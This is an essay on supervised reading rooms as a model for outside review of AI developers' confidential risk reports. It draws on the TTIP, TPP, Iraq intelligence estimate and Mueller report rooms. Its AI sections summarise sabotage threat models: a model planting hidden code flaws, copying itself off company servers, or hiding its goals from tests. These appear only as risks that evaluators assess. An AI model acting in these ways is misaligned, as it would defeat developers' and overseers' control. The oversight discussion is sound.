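# Supervised reading rooms for restricted documents as a model for AI safety review

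## Why AI safety reviewers are shown documents they may not keep

A supervised reading room lets approved people read restricted material but not copy it or take it away. Governments have used such rooms to show legislators classified files and draft treaties, including the texts of TTIP, the trade agreement that the European Union and the United States negotiated in the 2010s. Similarly, in some lawsuits, one side's expert inspects the other side's source code on a machine that allows no copying. In each case, the government or company that owns the material, called the holder, sets the terms for reading it.

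Outsiders want to check what the companies building the most capable AI systems claim about the dangers of their products, but much of the evidence is in documents the companies are unwilling to publish.

### What there is to check

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Many of these companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules for measuring and responding to severe risks from their models.

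The idea came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded mostly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though it relies heavily on free access to their models. It proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first pilot began that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such frameworks.

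The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical framework as having two stages. Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the company must add safeguards, test whether they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on training or releasing the model.

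A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a trial version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. The company's current policy calls for a report every three to six months. Each should cover threat models, evidence, safeguards, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

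These documents are long and complex. The one for August 2026 is 186 pages. An earlier one, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, covered only sabotage, meaning actions a model might take on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined eight ways this could happen, such as the model planting hidden flaws in code to help later models, or copying itself out of the company's computers. It also made four general claims, including that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's own tests.

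### Why the published version is not enough

A reviewer here is an outsider who reads such material to judge a claim. The public text often has too little detail for this. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader see whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. They also note that companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework".

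METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, shows what internal material can add to a review. Anthropic gave the reviewers five passages that it had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. One question concerned the practice tasks used to train the model, which Anthropic had scanned for incentives to seek power. METR at first found a significant gap in what the report disclosed about the scan. Anthropic then gave more details, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, and METR downgraded the problem to a minor one.

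In another exchange, Anthropic privately corrected a result it had reported, that the model was good at finishing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told the reviewers that the experiments had methodological flaws and that the true performance was probably lower. This information, which readers of the public report did not have, left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

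By METR's account, the five cut passages had no large influence on its conclusions. Several of the changes of mind came from asking questions, which suggests that access to the full text may not be enough on its own.

The gap between public and private text was more revealing in August 2026, when Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private text that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

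After reading that private version, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. They disagreed with the company about whether its mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, which METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls plausible. A review can also change the document. After examining the same section of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

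### Why the holder refuses copies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company keeps some safety information private because part of it "could be useful to malicious actors" and part is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

The worry about attackers is easiest to see in biology. A developer that tests whether its model helps with dangerous pathogens produces a record of how the model might help. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that publishing such results may raise awareness of how to misuse AI and so increase the risk under study. It proposes three tiers of disclosure, with only some results made public. Detailed descriptions of safeguards pose a similar problem because they also show attackers how to get around those safeguards.

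Competition probably accounts for more of the secrecy. Anthropic labelled four of its five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report as intellectual property and one as public safety. It went much further when METR studied how far AI was accelerating research inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, before wider release, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This conflict seems hard to resolve, because anyone judging how fast a laboratory is improving its models needs the same information as its rivals, namely what is making the models improve.

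METR checked whether the stated reasons for the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were honest, and mostly thought they were. One passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and some information in another could have been released with little harm. Otherwise, the reviewers thought disclosure would have hurt Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. This evidence covers only five short redactions in one report, and METR could assess them only because its reviewers had read the redacted text.

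These reasons explain why a developer does not publish a document. The concern with giving a trusted reviewer a copy is that the developer then depends on the reviewer's computers and discretion to keep it secret. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five large developers, four of which took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so a thief who got into its systems might find the secrets of several competitors in one place.

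METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on a given evaluation see what the model produced (METR, 2026). It still had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, and it treated both incidents as near-misses (METR, 2026). A document holder who reads METR's notice can reasonably conclude that even a careful reviewer is an extra place from which a document can leak.

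### The parts of a reading room

In a reading room, the document stays in the holder's custody and the reviewer comes to it. Rooms differ a good deal, depending on six decisions the holder has to make.

- Who is admitted. The holder may approve people by name, by office or by security clearance, and may ask for a signed promise of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest something close to a reading room when they propose showing certain information to part of an audit team, on site, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The rest of the team then has to take those colleagues' word for it.
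- What is on the table. This can be the full document, a redacted one, or a selection that the holder has made. It may be on paper, or on a screen that blocks saving, printing and copying, which is known as view-only access.
- What may be brought in. A ban on phones and laptops is the obvious rule, but the reviewer's own papers matter too. METR judged the Opus 4.6 report partly against its own measurements of what the model could do, and a reader without such figures to hand has less to compare the developer's claims with.
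- What may be taken out. Some holders allow nothing, some allow handwritten notes, and some allow notes after an official has looked through them. A check of this kind, whether on notes, on results or on a finished report, is an output review.
- Who watches. A guard or a camera can stop a reader from photographing a page. A guard cannot answer two dozen technical questions. A member of the developer's staff might, but would also see which pages the reviewer keeps going back to.
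- What may be said later. The reviewer may be free to publish conclusions only, or may need the holder's clearance for each passage. In the autumn 2026 assessment METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

A document's holder has four alternatives to a reading room. It can publish a redacted version, cutting the sensitive passages and letting everyone keep the rest. It can give the reviewer a full copy under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewer is then legally bound to guard. It can set up a computer enclave, a closed system where the reviewer can run programs on the holder's data but can take out only results that pass an output review. Or, if the holder is a developer, it can host an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company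 with its equipment and has access to some internal systems and staff. Six METR employees began working this way at Anthropic in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A reading room may offer less than embedding an evaluator in the company, who can follow decisions as people make them and talk to the staff directly. But embedding is new and expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for it, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A reading room should cost very little by comparison. It could plausibly also serve people who will never be embedded, such as a regulator's staff or an academic asked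 for a second opinion.

### Which tasks survive the rules

How useful a reading room is for AI safety depends on how much of a reviewer's work can be done inside it. The Frontier Model Forum breaks that work into several types. In replication testing, the assessor reruns the developer's tests to check whether the results are the same. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether a test measures what it should, for example whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. A holistic review follows the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Assessors may also test or attack the model using their own methods instead of the developer's.

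Two of these can't be done in a room that offers only documents. Rerunning a test or attacking a model requires access to the model, and sometimes to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer is very unlikely to give them to a visitor. Methodology reviews and holistic reviews rely mainly on documents, so they seem best suited to a reading room. But the Forum cautions that documents describe how a system should work, which may not be how it works in practice.

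Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Under these conditions, a reviewer who reaches a verdict from secret evidence offers a judgement that nobody else can examine, and Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop on that basis. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful, because many industries already rely on auditors who see confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders trust.

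The comparison with other industries seems to hold for only some claims. A financial auditor works from agreed rules for what counts as a correct account. An AI reviewer has something similar when the claim is that a scan failed on 4% of training tasks, since the developer either has a log that shows this or does not. No such log exists for the claim that a model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding its goals. METR had the unredacted report and the developer's answers to its questions, and still recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

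## How the reading rooms for the TTIP trade text worked

TTIP, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, would have shaped the rules for cars, chemicals, food, medicines and much else in the EU and the US. The US insisted on secrecy for any draft containing its proposals because it wanted negotiators to trust each other and did not want to reveal its tactical positions to other countries it might negotiate with later.

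The drafts were consolidated texts, which put both sides' proposals for a chapter into one document. The EU had begun publishing its own proposals in January 2015. But the two sides owned the consolidated texts jointly, and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, would not release them without American consent, so the more secretive side in effect set the terms for reading them.

In *Ombudsman's analysis of the Commission's follow-up reply in OI/10/2014/RA*, the European Ombudsman accepted that the American reasons could justify secrecy in principle, but wanted the Commission to check whether they still applied to a given document. The Ombudsman had warned in an earlier decision that US displeasure alone was not a good enough reason. The American worry about other countries resembles an AI developer's worry about competitors. Both are probably less afraid of the person in the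 reading room than of others who might later learn about the text.

The rules of the TTIP reading rooms are public, and several people who used the rooms have written about them. The people who read the text there were mostly legislators who expected to vote on the agreement, so they were reading to judge it, as the reviewer of an AI risk report does.

### From 30 readers to 28 capitals

At first only about 30 of the European Parliament's 751 members could read consolidated texts. Most were senior members of its trade committee, including the chair, the coordinators for the political groups and the rapporteurs, who draft the Parliament's position, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *TTIP negotiating documents and access* (2016). On 20 January 2015 the unit that handles the Parliament's classified papers told every member in an email, *EU RESTRICTED TTIP documents*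 (2015), that they could now read restricted documents written by the EU alone. Most members still could not see what the US had proposed.

Opening the rest took eleven months of negotiation with the Commission. The deal of 2 December 2015 let all members read consolidated texts in a secure room and take handwritten notes, according to the European Parliament's *All MEPs to have access to all confidential TTIP documents*.

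The Parliament had some leverage because the EU cannot adopt a trade agreement without its consent, and it had already rejected an earlier agreement on counterfeiting. The Commission may also have wanted to share more. Coremans (2017), in *From Access to Documents to Consumption of Information*, argues that the Commission went beyond its legal duties partly because a Parliament that had followed the talks was less likely to reject the result. Her study draws on nine interviews with officials and the five months she spent as a trainee with the trade committee's staff.

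National parliaments could make a similar threat, because TTIP might have needed their approval too. Intellectual Property Watch's *EU trade commissioner announces reading rooms for TTIP text in Germany* (2015) reported a warning from Norbert Lammert, president of Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, that it could not approve the agreement without a chance to check the text. Two days after the European Parliament's deal, the EU trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, announced reading rooms in all 28 EU capitals. *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts*, from the think tank IISD, linked the announcement to Lammert's requests.

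Until then, national officials had read consolidated texts in a Commission building in Brussels or in US embassies. The room in the Berlin embassy opened in May 2015, and 37 people had visited it by the following January, the German government reported (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stellungnahmen sowie Aufzeichnungen der Bundesregierung zu Verhandlungsdokumenten*, 2016). None of them was a minister (von Hein, *TTIP reading room*, 2016). Members of the Bundestag knew about the texts mainly at second hand, through written reports that the government sent them on some of the texts.

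Berlin's own room opened to members on 1 February 2016. Britain planned to have one ready for the July round of talks, according to the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*.

### One visit, step by step

The European Parliament set the rules for its own room in *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents*, which dates from January 2015, before access was widened. The rules for the rooms in the capitals are in the Council of the European Union's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015, document 14029/15). The Commission negotiated these with the US, and they were the same for every country. The two sets of rules are similar enough that one description of a visit can cover both.

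1. Briefing. Before a first visit, everyone needed a security briefing. Members of the European Parliament could take it in writing and send back a signed acknowledgement. Molly Scott Cato, a British Green member who went in early 2015, recalled in *I’ve seen the secrets of TTIP, and it is built for corporations* (2015) that she had to sign a document of some 14 pages, with reminders about espionage.
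2. Booking. The member emailed the Parliament's Classified Information Unit, which gave out slots of up to two hours, first come, first served. The room had two seats, but the unit normally admitted one person at a time.
3. Register. Staff wrote down who had come and when. In the capitals, a security officer also checked identification and recorded the title of every document the visitor read.
4. Declaration. The visitor signed a promise not to remove, photograph or copy the documents, and not to disclose them without permission.
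5. Locker. Phones and other electronic devices stayed outside. Scott Cato had to leave even her smallest belongings, because, the staff told her, cameras can now be tiny.
6. Reading. A member of staff had to be present for the whole visit. In the Parliament there was one copy of each consolidated text. National governments could choose between watermarked paper and computers with no network connection, no printer and disabled USB ports.
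7. Notes. Readers could write by hand and take their notes away. The Parliament made them use its own watermarked paper. In the capitals, notes could not be so full that they amounted to a copy.
8. Exit. The reader handed the document back, and the member of staff checked that it was complete and recorded the time.

Permission to take handwritten notes had to be negotiated, and the Parliament's rules cite two agreements from the documents' originators, in September 2014 and January 2015. However, neither set of rules required the supervisor to read the notes as readers left, so there was no formal output review. The limit on copying depended on the reader's honesty and on whether the supervisor noticed somebody writing a great deal.

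The Parliament's room was designed for about 30 regular readers, and its opening hours limited how quickly all 751 members could use it. It was open for 38.5 hours a week, which allowed 18 full two-hour visits by one person at a time. At that rate, it would have taken about 42 weeks for each member to go once. This is a rough guide, because the unit could fill both seats when demand was high and agree to other hours, and the Parliament may have changed the arrangements after December 2015.

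### Two hours in Berlin

The German room was in the economy ministry. Correctiv, an investigative newsroom, compared it to an internet cafe, with space for up to eight members at offline screens and a security officer on guard. It opened twice a day for two hours, by appointment. Members could take notes but could not copy quotations, which seems stricter than the Council's general rule.

In *What I didn't read in the TTIP reading room*, Katja Kipping described her visit on 2 February 2016, the day after the room opened. A guard had her lock away her jacket and bag and checked that she was not carrying a phone or camera. She then had to sit at an assigned desk. The room had dictionaries, and she had two hours to read about 300 pages.

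She had two hours to read 300 pages, or 24 seconds a page. If each page had 300 words, she would have needed to read 750 words a minute without stopping to take notes. That is around three times as fast as most people read ordinary prose, and she was reading legal drafting in a foreign language.

Kipping writes as though each member had two hours in total, but the Council's rules set no limit on return visits, so the sum somewhat understates how much a member could read. At three minutes a page, reading all the pages would take 15 hours, or eight visits. A member could also choose to read a single chapter. The German government counted twelve consolidated texts at the time, so the average one would have been about 25 pages long, and two hours would allow almost five minutes a page.

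That seems like enough time to find out what a chapter says on a particular point, but it's much too little to judge the whole agreement, because a concession in one chapter may only make sense alongside a demand in another. The amount of text was also growing. By May there were consolidated texts for 17 chapters, 15 of which had reached the national governments.

More time would not have solved all of Kipping's problems. She gave an example from an insider's report, not from the reading room. The US had assured the EU that it could still pass "science-based regulations", but the US considers many European food rules unscientific, so a good trade lawyer might use that phrase to attack them. A reader who does not already know about that dispute will probably miss the problem, however long she has to read.

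There was some confusion about what the documents were. Kipping described them as texts the two sides had already agreed on, and the European Parliament had called them draft compromises in its announcement. But two weeks before her visit, the German government had told the Bundestag that a consolidated text showed only that both sides had submitted legal wording, not that they agreed.

She also noticed many typing errors, such as "teh" for "the". She suspected that officials had planted them to trace a leaked copy to its source, although careless typing would also explain them.

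### What a leak would have cost

Anyone who broke the rules would lose access and could face disciplinary or legal action. In Germany, a member who made the contents public could go to prison, according to von Hein.

The bigger threat was that all users could lose their national reading rooms. The US had agreed to these rooms only as a trial, and the Council of the European Union recorded that the US might withdraw its consent for any or all of them if there was an unauthorised disclosure. The US did not have to show who was responsible, so a leak by one careless member in one capital could have closed the rooms in the other 27 and sent their users back to the Commission's room in Brussels. TTIP texts still leaked in 2016.

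A collective penalty gives readers a strong reason to be careful, and perhaps to watch each other. But it also punishes people who have done nothing wrong, and it only works if access is a favour the holder can take back. The visitor rules described access as a sign of exceptional trust. Kipping objected to this because she thought elected members had a right to the information. An AI developer that opened a reading room voluntarily could make the same threat to its reviewers, but the threat would be weaker against a regulator with a legal right to see the document.

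### Better than before, but how good?

Officials mostly defended the rooms by comparing them with earlier arrangements. Sigmar Gabriel, the German economy minister, said that parliamentarians were finally getting "their right to read". He also told reporters that the arrangement was no milestone for transparency and that he would have preferred a room in the Bundestag itself. Jürgen Hardt (2016), the German official responsible for relations with the US, was more enthusiastic in *Statement by the Coordinator of Transatlantic Cooperation*. He had lobbied for national parliaments to see the documents, and he expected that it would now be easier to answer criticism with facts.

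A defender of the rooms could add that the US was no more generous to its own legislators. Intellectual Property Watch's *TTIP EU commissioner points finger at US secrecy investor state provisions* (2014) reported that Karel De Gucht, Malmström's predecessor, complained about an American reading room where members of Congress could not bring staff and had to "leave empty-handed". He said that the EU did not do things this way. By his account, Europeans got slightly better terms, because they could keep their notes.

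The German government made a more practical case for the reading room in May 2016, in an answer to the Greens published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *TTIP* (2016). Members could bring their own papers, put technical questions to ministry staff and ask for an interpreter. Each revised text opened with notes on what had changed and showed which side had proposed each passage. The room also held the older versions, for comparison, and the Commission's reports on earlier negotiating rounds.

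I expect these aids would help a reader considerably, and a developer could provide most of them cheaply for an AI risk report. The weak point is the staff, who worked for a minister who strongly supported the agreement. A sceptical member might reasonably have wanted to ask somebody else.

But members of the Bundestag could not bring anyone with them. The Greens complained that they had to read without their staff, even though the European Parliament's room admitted some staff. Katharina Dröge and two Green colleagues challenged the ban on vetted staff in court. In February 2017 the General Court (2017) dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether the ban was lawful, because nobody could challenge measures of this kind before it.

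It's hard to see what the ban achieved. Every additional reader could leak the text, but a vetted adviser who has signed the same declaration does not seem riskier than a politician, and may well be less tempted to talk.

The US also refused to let the outside experts in the Commission's TTIP advisory group see consolidated texts, even though they were bound to secrecy and could already read classified EU documents in a secure room. The European Ombudsman could not understand why the Commission had given in so readily. Excluding these experts seems to me the worst feature of the arrangement, because they were among the people best able to interpret the text, and many of those who could read it needed that help.

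The consolidated texts existed only in English, which made the task harder for some readers. Malmström told German members that the Commission would translate the final draft but not the working versions, according to Correctiv. An interpreter can help with a difficult clause, but it is less clear how one would help someone read 300 pages in two hours.

### What readers could do with what they had learned

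Members of the European Parliament could base political action on the information, as long as they kept the text itself confidential. They could also ask questions at closed meetings, where the EU's chief negotiator briefed a group of members before and after each round of talks. Coremans counted 35 meetings of this group on TTIP between 2013 and 2016, as well as seven technical briefings. The group's meetings drew an average of 22 members in 2015. Officials used the meetings to explain points in the documents and to say things they preferred not to put in writing.

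These meetings may have been as useful as the reading room itself. Similarly, Anthropic's answers seem to have influenced METR more than the cut passages did.

Members of the Bundestag were in a weaker position. They could not speak publicly about the contents or quote them in debates. The Greens said they could not even discuss what they had read with their own staff or outside experts. Members could still have based their votes on what they had read, but the talks stopped after the US election of November 2016, and no parliament ever voted on TTIP.

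Readers could share only an overall verdict, and those verdicts matched the views they already held. Hardt, a supporter who had seen the documents in his official role, said that both sides were keeping to their mandates and that the agreement would benefit both. Scott Cato, an opponent who had visited when most members could see only the EU's own papers, left without feeling reassured.

Kipping found a way around the rules by reporting what she had not found in the texts. Gabriel had claimed that TTIP would be especially good for small and medium-sized businesses, and she wrote that she had seen nothing that even vaguely supported this. One of the consolidated texts was a chapter on these businesses. Nobody outside the room could check whether she had understood that chapter correctly, or had even reached it in her two hours.

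## How members of the US Congress read restricted texts

The US government let its own legislators read draft trade agreements only under rules similar to those of the TTIP rooms. Members of Congress also read intelligence assessments and sensitive law-enforcement files in guarded rooms. In a few cases, journalists have found out roughly how many members went, which matters because a reading room works as a check only if people read the documents there.

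### Files and briefings

Many of the rooms are SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which the government accredits for handling classified intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that one is deep in the Capitol basement and others are around the complex.

Each chamber has a security office that sets the rules for storing files and clearing staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes tight limits on who can help a member read. Representatives and senators can normally have only two personal aides with security clearances, although senators on some committees can have a third. In the House, personal aides cannot get access to sensitive compartmented information, the specially controlled intelligence that gives SCIFs their name, so a representative must read it alone or rely on committee staff.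 All representatives swear an oath not to disclose classified information; senators do not, but their cleared aides sign nondisclosure agreements.

The House Intelligence Committee can show a representative from outside the committee all or part of a document, offer a briefing instead, or refuse. It also decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide. For some covert operations, the president can choose to inform only eight members of Congress, namely the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.

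A briefing is easier to follow than a file because an official explains the subject and answers questions, but members hear only what the official includes or what they think to ask about. Someone who reads the file can see its caveats and its authors' disagreements, though there may be nobody to explain them. A former chief counsel to the Senate Intelligence Committee thought Congress relied too much on being told things. In The Washington Post's *Oversee?* (2004), the lawyer recalled that the head of the CIA had told the committees every year from 1997 that Osama bin Laden was one of the top three threats to the country, but Congress never demanded to know whether bin Laden could attack inside the United States.

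### The TPP room

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement that the US negotiated with 11 other Pacific Rim countries. In May 2015 the Senate was debating a "fast-track" bill, under which Congress would give up its right to amend the agreement. During the debate, senators could read the draft agreement in a soundproof room in the Capitol basement.

An NPR report carried by GBH (2015), the Boston public broadcaster, set out the rules. Members handed over their phones and left any notes in the room. They could bring only aides with high-level clearances, could not ask outside lawyers or industry experts to analyse the wording, and could not tell the public what they had read. The room had no computer for looking things up, but a confused member could ask an official from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency negotiating the agreement.

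Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, complained that this made the text very hard to understand. It was hundreds of pages long and full of jargon and cross-references, and Brown admitted he had not read all of it. He said that members usually had better access to documents about the CIA, defence and sanctions on Iran, and more help from staff with them.

Barbara Boxer, a Democratic senator from California, objected more to the rule on notes. In a speech reported in The Intercept's *You Can Read My Notes?*, she said a guard first told her she couldn't take notes, then said she could if she handed them over to be filed. She replied "Not on your life", because officials would be able to read them. Officials might well learn from a member's notes which clauses she planned to attack. The US later let members of the European Parliament keep their TTIP notes.

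USTR gave a much more favourable account in *Promoting Transparency in Negotiations*. It said that every member could review the full text, including the parts still under negotiation, with staff. It also said that it had written plain-English summaries of the chapters, shown American proposals to congressional committees before taking them to the talks, and held over 1,800 briefings. Its official advisory committees, which included labour unions and environmental groups, could also read the text.

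Both accounts can be true. Members could see every page, but under conditions that made the text hard to analyse. The briefings averaged little more than three for each of the 535 members over several years, and USTR did not say how many people attended each one or how closely they went through the text. The briefers also worked for the government that wanted the agreement. Letting unions and environmental groups read the draft probably did more for independent scrutiny, but it may have been little help to a member who couldn't take the wording to an outside expert.

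The administration argued that publishing terms too early would make bargaining harder. Robert Mnookin, head of Harvard Law School's negotiation programme, agreed that negotiators need to explore concessions in private, because critics would otherwise shoot many of them down before anyone knew what the other side might offer in return. This is a good reason to keep the draft from the public, but a weaker reason to stop a senator from keeping notes or consulting a lawyer who has promised secrecy.

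The government also promised to publish the final text at least 60 days before the president signed it. Outside experts could not help members understand the text until it was published. By then the negotiations would be over, and under fast-track Congress could only accept or reject the agreement.

The public does not know how many members used the room. Brown was willing to bet that none of his Senate colleagues had read the whole text and that most had not spent even a couple of hours on it. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, guessed that the number who had read it was "in the single digits", but he had no inside knowledge, and USTR had turned down his request to see it. When The Intercept asked the House and Senate security offices which members had visited, neither would answer or confirm that it kept a log.

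### The Iraq estimate

The evidence is better for the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. The agencies issued it in October 2002, days before Congress voted on whether to authorise war with Iraq. All members of Congress, and aides with clearances, could read the 92-page classified version in secure rooms.

The agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. But the full estimate also recorded doubts, as Brooks Jackson of FactCheck explains in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*. Experts at the Department of Energy thought some aluminium tubes were more likely meant for rocket launchers than for enriching uranium. The State Department's analysts saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme.

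Few members read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq. In 2004 the Washington Post reported, citing aides who guarded the document, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The Hill asked senators directly in 2007. *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* reported that 22 said they had read the full estimate before voting, while 38 said they had not or could not remember. The rest declined to comment or did not reply.

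The lower count is probably closer to the truth. Jackson suspected that the total was inflated because, by 2007, senators were embarrassed to admit they had voted on a war without reading the evidence. A former senior intelligence staffer told The Hill it was certain that fewer than ten senators had read the estimate. John Edwards, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had read it, then withdrew the claim. The Post had cited a log that senators had to sign, but a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman later said that no record of readers existed. Even by the highest count, fewer than a quarter of the Senate read the document.

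It's unclear how much difference more readers would have made. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee in 2002, said that reading the estimate led him to vote against the war, and he had urged his colleagues to read it. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote no. But Pat Roberts read the same 92 pages and concluded that Iraq had the weapons, and Joe Biden, who also said he had read them, voted for war. Russ Feingold, who had seen only a draft, found the official briefings unconvincing. The full text gave sceptics grounds for doubt, but many readers would probably still have trusted its main conclusions.

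### The Mueller report

Robert Mueller, a special counsel, investigated how Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. In April 2019, Attorney General William Barr published Mueller's report with parts blacked out. Barr also offered to let 12 members of Congress read a less redacted version. They were the eight leaders who can receive secret notice of covert operations, plus the senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's judiciary committee.

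The House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 116-105* (2019) describes the terms. Each of the 12 members could bring one aide. They could read at the Justice Department for a week in late April and then in a secure room on Capitol Hill for another week. They could take notes, but the department would keep them and carry them between the two sites. Readers could not discuss what they had seen with other members. The version they could read still had grand jury evidence redacted, as federal law protects it, but the department said that it showed 98.5% of the report.

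By the eve of Barr's Senate testimony on 1 May, two of the 12 congressional leaders offered a less-redacted Mueller report had looked at it, according to a Politico count quoted in Outside the Beltway's *10 of 12 Congressional Leaders Offered Access to Less-Redacted Mueller Report*. They were Doug Collins and Lindsey Graham, both Republicans, and a third Republican, Mitch McConnell, planned to do so. Collins said the hidden passages "didn't change anything" and that a reader could guess some of them from the rest of the report. Graham said much the same, but acknowledged at the hearing that he had not read it all. Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, was satisfied with the public version, according to The Week's *Barr offered 6 Democrats a less redacted Mueller report*.

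All six Democrats refused to go. In a letter to Barr, Pelosi, Schumer and colleagues (2019) objected that they would be unable to discuss the full report "even with other Committee Members", and that the offer gave them no way to get the grand jury material. Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, added that he could not accept terms that left most of Congress uninformed. He did not object to using a reading room, and in a letter of 3 May, among emails that the U.S. Department of Justice later released, he asked that all members of Congress and appropriate staff be allowed to read the report in a secure room.

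Republicans on the committee thought Nadler was more interested in a court case than in the contents. They pointed out that he was demanding material for his work while refusing to read the part already available to him. James Joyner, writing in Outside the Beltway, sympathised with the Democrats' demand but found it bizarre that they would not at least send an aide.

### Why so few members go

Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for the TPP text, which was very long, than for the other two cases. At two minutes a page, the Iraq estimate would have taken about three hours to read, and senators had it for around ten days before they voted on the war. The Mueller report had 448 pages, but its readers already had the public version and needed to read only the passages that Barr had restored. They had ample time for this, since the department's room was open from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. each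 day that week (The Washington Times, 2019).

Members could have made time to read these two documents if they had thought it important enough. *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* (Oleszek, 2004) explains why they often don't make time for oversight. Many members see monitoring the executive as tedious and thankless, and it takes time away from helping constituents and passing laws, which bring clearer political rewards.

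Some members would not read the documents even without the guards and locked doors. Seven weeks after the redacted Mueller report came out, when it was already a best-selling book, The Texas Tribune asked the state's 38 members whether they had read all of it (*We asked every Texan in Congress*, 2019). More than a dozen said they had. This suggests that a published document gets more readers in Congress than the six senators in the Post's count, but that many members still do not read it.

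On Iraq, senators mostly said that they had not needed the full estimate. John Kerry had read the summary and said that senior officials had given him the information "straight". Hillary Clinton came to regret voting for the war but still said she had not needed to read the whole estimate, according to PolitiFact. Busy people reasonably rely on summaries, but the officials giving these briefings belonged to an administration that wanted the war, and the full estimate was the obvious place to check whether they had left anything out.

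A lack of expert help explains more about the TPP. As with TTIP, more hours with the draft could not replace a trade lawyer, so members who gave up early may have been sensible to do so. The Iraq survey offers weaker support. All but one of the Democrats on the Intelligence Committee recalled reading the estimate, whereas only a handful of senators outside the committee did. Committee members had specialist staff, but reading intelligence was also their job, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Expertise seems to have mattered least for the Mueller report, which set out its findings in ordinary prose, and each reader could bring an aide.

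The remaining explanation is that reading has a drawback, because members who have seen a secret must be careful about what they say afterwards. A senator who has read the draft of a trade deal has to remember which facts came from it and which came from the newspapers, while one who has read only the newspapers can speculate freely. Eric Swalwell, a House Democrat who later gained access to the Mueller files, spoke of the "added burden" of being extraordinarily responsible with the information.

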